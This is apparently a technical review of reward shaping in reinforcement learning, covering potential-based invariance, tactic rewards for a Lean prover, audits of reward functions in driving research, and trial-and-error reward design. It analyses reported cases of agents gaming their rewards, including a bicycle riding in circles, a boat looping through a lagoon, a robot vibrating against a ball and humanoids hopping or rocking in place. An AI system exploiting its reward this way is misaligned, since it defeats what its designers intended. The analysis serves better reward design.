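| Starting model and problem set | Before training | Outcome reward only | Outcome and tactic rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
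| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

With 32 attempts, adding tactic rewards improved on outcome-only training by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points. The gains were consistent in direction, but most were no larger than one or two standard deviations. Tactic rewards alone did worse than the two rewards combined. With STP-Lean, they left the MiniF2F result almost unchanged at 56.8%.

Kim and Yun use potential-based shaping to explain why such scores make sense. Their ideal potential is the probability that a partial proof will lead to a valid proof. This probability rises with each correct tactic and falls to zero at the first error. They call this a "normative model" and don't claim that their actual scores are guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

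They are right not to claim one. They show that, without discounting, the scores in any single attempt can be written as changes in a potential that ends at zero. But different attempts at the same theorem need different potentials. A successful proof with five tactics has a total score of 5, so the potential at the start would have to be −5. If a five-tactic attempt goes wrong at the third tactic, the total is −0.4, so the starting potential would have to be 0.4. The invariance theorem requires the starting state to have one value, whatever happens later. The scores also give longer successful proofs a higher total, although average proof length stayed stable during training.

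Another limit of checking steps exactly is that a valid step may bring a proof no closer to completion. In one failed attempt at an Olympiad problem about an unknown function, the model substituted particular numbers into the equation nine times, then called a tactic that couldn't finish the proof. Lean accepted the substitutions because they were valid, so they received only the milder penalty, although they had made no progress toward a proof.

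### Whether the added reward caused the success

A system that succeeds with added rewards might have succeeded without them. Large projects usually introduce new rewards together with faster simulators, bigger networks or better starting policies, any of which could explain the success. Designers also revise a reward until training works, and may not put the same effort into the version without it. In a fair test, both versions have the same starting policy, training budget and amount of tuning, and are scored on the original task.

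The works above come close to this standard to different degrees:

| Work | Comparison without the added rewards | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Yes, ten runs each | The task already gave feedback at every step |
| Malysheva and colleagues | Yes, five repeats | They chose the potential on the same task |
| Seo and colleagues | No, they compared learning methods | The contribution of each term is unknown |
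| Hidaka and colleagues | Yes, from the same starting policy | One seed |
| Berner and colleagues | Yes, at a small scale | The horizon changed too |
| Kim and Yun | Yes, with two starting models | Small differences |

Even a fair test of this kind can't show whether a direct reward helped the learner find a good policy or changed which policy was best. To distinguish the two effects, the experimenter needs a third version that supplies the same knowledge in the form of a potential. Of these six works, only the humanoid benchmark includes all three versions.

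## Reported failures and studies of how people design rewards

A designer who rewards progress can make it more profitable to keep making progress than to finish. In the five-cell corridor, a flat bonus of 1 for each step right had this effect, while a bonus of 0.1 did not. To find the limit, call the bonus b. Entering the goal from cell 4 brings 1 + b, and pacing between cells 4 and 3 forever brings

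0.9b / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74b

This is more than 1 + b once b exceeds about 0.27. The best policy is then to walk up to the last cell before the goal and turn back.

The limit on b also depends on the discount factor γ. It equals (1 − γ²)/(γ² + γ − 1), which is 0.27 at γ = 0.9 but 0.02 at γ = 0.99. A bonus of 0.1 is therefore harmless at γ = 0.9 but changes the best policy at γ = 0.99. A designer who raises γ to handle a longer corridor can alter the best policy without changing the reward.

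If the added reward is a potential difference instead of a flat bonus, the learner loses reward for each step back, so it gains nothing from the loop at any value of γ.

### The bicycle and the soccer robot

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used Sarsa to train a simulated bicycle to stay upright and ride to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the learner for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The learner rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

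If the reward were 1 for every metre gained, with no penalty for metres lost and no discounting, the whole ride to the goal would earn 1,000. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle 60 metres closer and then takes it 60 metres back, so each lap would earn 60. After 17 laps the learner would have collected more than the direct ride earns, and it could keep circling. Circles of a certain radius are also physically stable for a bicycle, which made circling easy to keep up.

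Ng, Harada and Russell reported a similar failure in a soccer robot. Its task was to score goals, and its designers added a reward for touching the ball. The robot stayed beside the ball and touched it over and over. In his lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes the robot as "vibrating" against the ball without ever trying to score. A smaller reward for each touch might have helped, but Parr notes that the balance is hard to get right. For example, if a goal is worth 1 and a touch 0.01, a hundred touches are worth as much as a goal.

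*Policy invariance under reward transformations* traces well-known bugs of this kind to rewards that are not potential-based. For the bicycle, the fix is to make the penalty for moving a metre away from the goal equal to the reward for moving a metre closer. With a potential for having the ball, the soccer robot would receive a reward when it wins the ball and lose that reward when it loses the ball. For tasks without discounting, Parr's rule requires the shaping rewards around any closed loop to add up to zero.

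Benchmark designers now build in this repair. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* tasks, where a simulated robot must reach a marked spot, the reward at each step is the reduction in distance to the goal since the previous step, multiplied by a constant. A robot that drives in a circle back to its starting point therefore earns a total of zero. The formula leaves out the discount factor, so it isn't exactly invariant for a learner that discounts future rewards. By the same algebra as for the humanoid benchmark, the remainder is a small penalty at every step for being far from the goal, which still encourages the intended behaviour.

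### Three failures with a Lego brick

Bonuses for the stages of a task can fail in less obvious ways. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. They trained it with DDPG. With a reward only for bricks that were stacked, the learner made no progress at all, so they added rewards for the steps on the way:

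| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |
| Moving the fingers towards the first brick | rises from 0 to 0.125 |
| Moving the held brick towards the second | rises from 0.25 to 0.5 |

With the grasping reward alone, the arm slowly learned to grasp. Adding the reward for reaching the brick made this much faster, but the arm still didn't get beyond grasping. It learned the full task only when the two gradually rising rewards were also added.

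While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues ran into three failures. In the first, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. The program measured the brick's height from the wrong point (on its underside, according to a later account), and flipping the brick raised that point. In the second, the arm picked up the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the third, it held the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began.

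The refusal to stack may not mean that the best policy had changed. Popov and colleagues report returns above 100 in episodes of 150 steps, so the arm evidently received these rewards at every step, not just once. Suppose letting go of the brick costs ten steps without any reward. At the values in the table, the arm loses 2.5 and then earns 0.75 more per step than before, so it is ahead after four steps. Stacking is clearly better, but a learner that has never completed a stack has experienced only the loss. (The values may have been different when the failure happened.)

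One fix was to reward moving the held brick towards the other one, so that progress after the grasp also earned reward. Popov and colleagues also tried starting episodes partway through the task, at random points along the path of an already trained controller. With these starts, every learner mastered the full task within a million steps using only the reward for stacked bricks. This supports changing the starting states before adding rewards, although this method requires a trained controller.

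### A boat race with a faulty score

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe a failure that involved no added reward. They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and used the game's score as the reward. They assumed a high score would mean finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course.

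The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

This looks like the bicycle's circling, but here the designer has to replace the score itself, because there is no F to remove or turn into a potential. Staying in the lagoon would still be the best policy if the designer added a potential-based reward for progress around the course, since the invariance theorem shows that such a reward does not change which policies are optimal. Clark and Amodei suggested learning from human demonstrations, asking people to rate the agent's episodes, or transferring a reward from many similar games. They did not report testing any of these on the boat.

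### Telling the faults apart

The behaviour alone doesn't show which reward is to blame. For finding loopholes, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest estimating the return of what the agent did, then the return of the same episode with the undesirable part taken out. With a separate shaping reward we can make this comparison twice, once for r + F and once for r alone:

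| Fault | Bad behaviour's return from r + F | Its return from r alone | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| F changes the best policy | Higher than the intended behaviour's | Lower | Bicycle, soccer robot |
| F only misleads early learning | Lower | Lower | Long corridor, probably the refusal to stack |
| The environment reward is wrong | (F is not the cause) | Higher | Boat race |

A designer can correct the first fault by giving F the potential-based form. This doesn't help with the second, which can occur even with a valid potential, as in the grid runs where the agent kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out. More exploration, a better potential or easier starting states might help. To correct the third, the designer has to write a new environment reward.

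Later accounts often blur these distinctions. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call the boat's targets a shaping reward and use the flipped brick to show how hard it is to specify a final outcome. According to the people who ran the experiments, however, the boat's targets were the game's own score, and the brick's height was an added reward for grasping. Parr's version of the bicycle story also gives a different cause. He describes an extra reward for balancing, which could make circling the best policy if turning towards the goal risked a fall. The bicycle circles in both versions, but a penalty for moving away from the goal would not remove a reward for balancing.

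### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues describe the clearest recent example of an added term changing the goal, a DoorKey agent that walked in circles to collect a generated bonus for each step forward. In other recent failures, the task's original reward caused the problem.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods like Wang and colleagues' repair loop, in which a language model writes and revises the reward. The researchers score the results using each simulated environment's reference reward, which the language model doesn't see. In two tasks where a humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies reached more than 75% of the reference reward. Two raters judged all nine unnatural, and some of the robots flailed wildly.

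To check whether the generated rewards were responsible, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well on the reference reward, so the fault lay in the reference reward. The score was also at fault in another task, where a robot scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

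*Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for NVIDIA's robot simulator Isaac Sim, includes a milder case. The reward was the robot's forward speed multiplied by a measure of how closely it faced the commanded direction. Training became faster, but when the command pointed behind the robots, they drove there in reverse, because both numbers were negative and their product was positive. According to the tutorial, this may be acceptable. It is a failure only if the designer wanted the robots to turn and drive forward, a preference the reward did not include.

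Cases like these cannot show how often shaping goes wrong. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of agents exploiting their instructions by 2020, but nobody had counted the agents that behaved as intended. Designers also fix many failures without publishing them. Studies of reward functions and of the people who write them better indicate how common the underlying mistakes are.

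### Reward functions in driving research

Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They included every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and some from respected venues closer to driving. They studied ten more closely and wrote to the authors for missing details. Only one of the ten papers had fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

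They were confident that 13 of the 19 reward functions included shaping, and thought that two more arguably did. The added terms rewarded the car for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping its distance from other vehicles or steering straight, and one penalized changing lanes. Each term reasonably encourages good driving, but it's easy to think of a situation where it would encourage the wrong action. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

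Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight separated its shaping rewards from the reward that defined the task, and none discussed policy invariance. Only two acknowledged using shaping. These papers are evidence against the claim in Parr's slides that everybody changed how they did shaping after the 1999 theorem.

#### Crashing or staying parked

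Knox and colleagues then compared two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. People would prefer the parked car, but of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher one.

Suppose the car earns 1 for each kilometre of a 10-kilometre trip and loses 3 for a collision. Crashing halfway then gives 5 − 3 = 2, which is more than the 0 for staying parked. The same is true for any collision penalty below 5.

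A larger penalty can still be far too small. With a penalty of 15, a trip that ends in a crash earns −10 and a successful trip earns 10, so a car that crashes on every second trip gets the same total reward as one that stays parked. Two such trips cover 15 kilometres, so the car breaks even at one crash per 15 kilometres. For it to break even at one crash per million kilometres, the penalty would have to be about a million.

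The remaining two reward functions failed a test of this sort. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would approve of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate such a driver does. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

These results concern the reward functions, not how the cars trained with them drive. Knox and colleagues found no obviously catastrophic loopholes in the learned driving, perhaps because the designers had already noticed them and adjusted the reward. The calculation also leaves out discounting, although nearly all the learners used it. But a fault in the reward is still there even if no learner has exploited it, and a better learner might exploit it.

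Designers set the low penalties because an untrained agent that is penalized heavily for every crash soon learns not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest choosing a true penalty suitable for real roads, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the driving improves. The temporary reduction is a form of shaping, and it can't affect the best policy once it has ended.

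*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a general measure of how closely a reward function agrees with a person's preferences over behaviors. The measure is only as reliable as the preferences people give, and it can miss comparisons they don't think to make, such as between a parked car and a crash.

### Tuning by trial and error

The researchers behind eight of the driving papers explained how they had designed their rewards. In all eight cases, they had chosen some terms and weights, trained an agent, looked at the result and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of the 24 experts surveyed had also used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

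Booth and colleagues used a small grid called Hungry Thirsty to find out what this does to a reward. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step. The task is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

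The true reward is 1 for each step on which the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. A designer can replace it with any four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The designer can therefore include a hint, such as some reward for not being thirsty, since the agent must drink before it can eat.

#### Rewards that suit one learner

In the first part of the study, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learners for 2,000 episodes with 5,196 such reward functions. They judged each function by performance on the true task, not by the reward it gave, and averaged the results over ten trials. They then varied either the discount factor (0.99, 0.8 or 0.5) or the learning rate (0.05 or 0.25).

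Some reward functions did well with one setting and badly with another, and their rankings under different settings were largely uncorrelated. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that the designer has found a reward that suits one learner rather than the task. They found the same problem when they switched between deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

This can happen with the corridor bonus, where a bonus of 0.1 is safe at γ = 0.9 but harmful at γ = 0.99. A potential can also be overfitted, but this affects only learning speed. In Müller and Kudenko's grids, the shift in the potential that worked depended on the starting Q-values.

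Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms less reliable. If a team tunes a reward using its own method and then tests another method with the same reward, the comparison favors the team's method.

#### What experts got wrong

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in Hungry Thirsty, choosing the algorithm, its settings and the reward. By their analysis, 68% overfitted the reward to the algorithm and settings they chose. (68% of 30 isn't a whole number, so the figure probably covers only some of the experts.) More seriously, 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy was not the one they wanted. With so few participants, the true rate among similar experts could be anywhere between about 36% and 70%, which is still high for a task with a 4 by 4 grid and a reward made up of four numbers.

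The experts tended to treat rewards as ratings of how good each situation was. But an agent adds up rewards over time, so a lower-rated situation can be worth more if the agent can stay in it.

Suppose an expert gives a reward of 1 for not being hungry, 0.7 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. This order is sensible, but if the food and water are six steps apart, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water, keep drinking and never eat. An agent that does this is free of thirst about 90% of the time and earns about 0.63 per step. An agent that eats whenever it can earns only about 0.53 per step, because it spends much of its time walking and often becomes thirsty on the way and has to turn back.

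The expert wanted to show that drinking is useful, and a potential could do this safely. With a potential of 0.7 for not being thirsty, the agent would gain reward when it drank and lose reward when it became thirsty again, so standing at the water would bring no lasting gain.

Hungry Thirsty has only four situations to reward and no rewards for location, so there are fewer ways to get the reward wrong than in a real task. However, the participants were working on an exercise, and might have checked a reward more carefully before using it on an expensive robot. The figures are good evidence that experience doesn't prevent these mistakes, but they don't measure how often finished systems fail.

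### The case for shaping without invariance

Many designers would say that only the policy they get after limited training matters, because no learner in practice reaches the best policy under r + F. If they judge that policy by a separate measure, such as the number of races finished, a non-invariant F that produces good results is acceptable.

A 2009 theory by Singh, Lewis and Barto supports this position. It distinguishes the reward that a learner maximizes from the learner's fitness, which is the designer's measure of success. In this theory, the best training reward is the one that produces the agent with the highest fitness, and it need not be the fitness measure itself. In their version of Hungry Thirsty, the best reward they found also rewarded the agent for drinking.

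Jeon and colleagues note that most successes in robot learning have come from direct rewards without a guarantee of invariance. The pivoting humanoid and OpenAI Five both used such rewards. Researchers judged the humanoid by how far it moved the box and OpenAI Five by the games it won. Booth and colleagues point out that even Sutton and Barto, who advise designers to reward the outcome and not the method, add an exploration bonus to the reward of one of their agents.

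Knox and colleagues accept part of the argument. They object to tuning r, the reward that defines the task, until an agent performs well, because this changes the problem to suit the solution. But they consider it legitimate to tune a separate shaping reward, F, by trial and error, since F is part of the method. They also recommend reporting the return from r alone, so that readers can tell whether the agent has improved at the task or only at collecting F.

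The defence is weakest when training continues after the test. With a corridor bonus of 0.3, just above the limit, α = 0.5 and random moves on 10% of steps, the learner's first step from cell 4 takes it into the goal in about half of all runs. In those runs, it then goes straight to the goal in nearly every episode, and the value of that step settles at 1.3. Stepping left from cell 4 is worth slightly more, 1.32, but the learner corrects its estimate of that value only when a random move takes it left, about once in 20 visits. The estimate passes 1.3 after about six such moves, which takes around 120 episodes. After that, the learner turns back at cell 4 and enters the goal only through a random move.

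A designer who measured success after 50 episodes would have approved this reward. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which is when such a fault would appear. Like longer training, a stronger learning algorithm can expose such a fault. Krakovna and colleagues warn that it may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss.

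A reward that led to good behaviour in testing may also reward different behaviour in a new environment. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the designer's reward only as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment. The agent then acts cautiously in unfamiliar environments, where that evidence is weak. The paper's experiments suggest that this can reduce the harm from a badly specified reward.

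The separate measure can also be wrong. The hopping and rocking humanoids in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* scored well on the kind of measure that the defence relies on. Human ratings of whether a robot had completed its task agreed fairly well with the benchmark score in simple table-top tasks (a correlation of 0.78), but much less in patient-care tasks (0.36) and for the humanoids (0.26). Watching the robot on video isn't enough either, because video doesn't show how hard it is pressing on someone's arm.

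A tuned shaping term F that can change the optimal policy is easiest to defend when the designer keeps the exact policy that passed testing, uses it under the same conditions, and can measure success directly, as in a game with a clear winner. It is much harder to defend when other people will reuse the reward with new algorithms, longer training or different environments. Published reward functions are often reused in this way, and most of the shaped ones that Knox and colleagues studied closely were published without identifying which terms were shaping.
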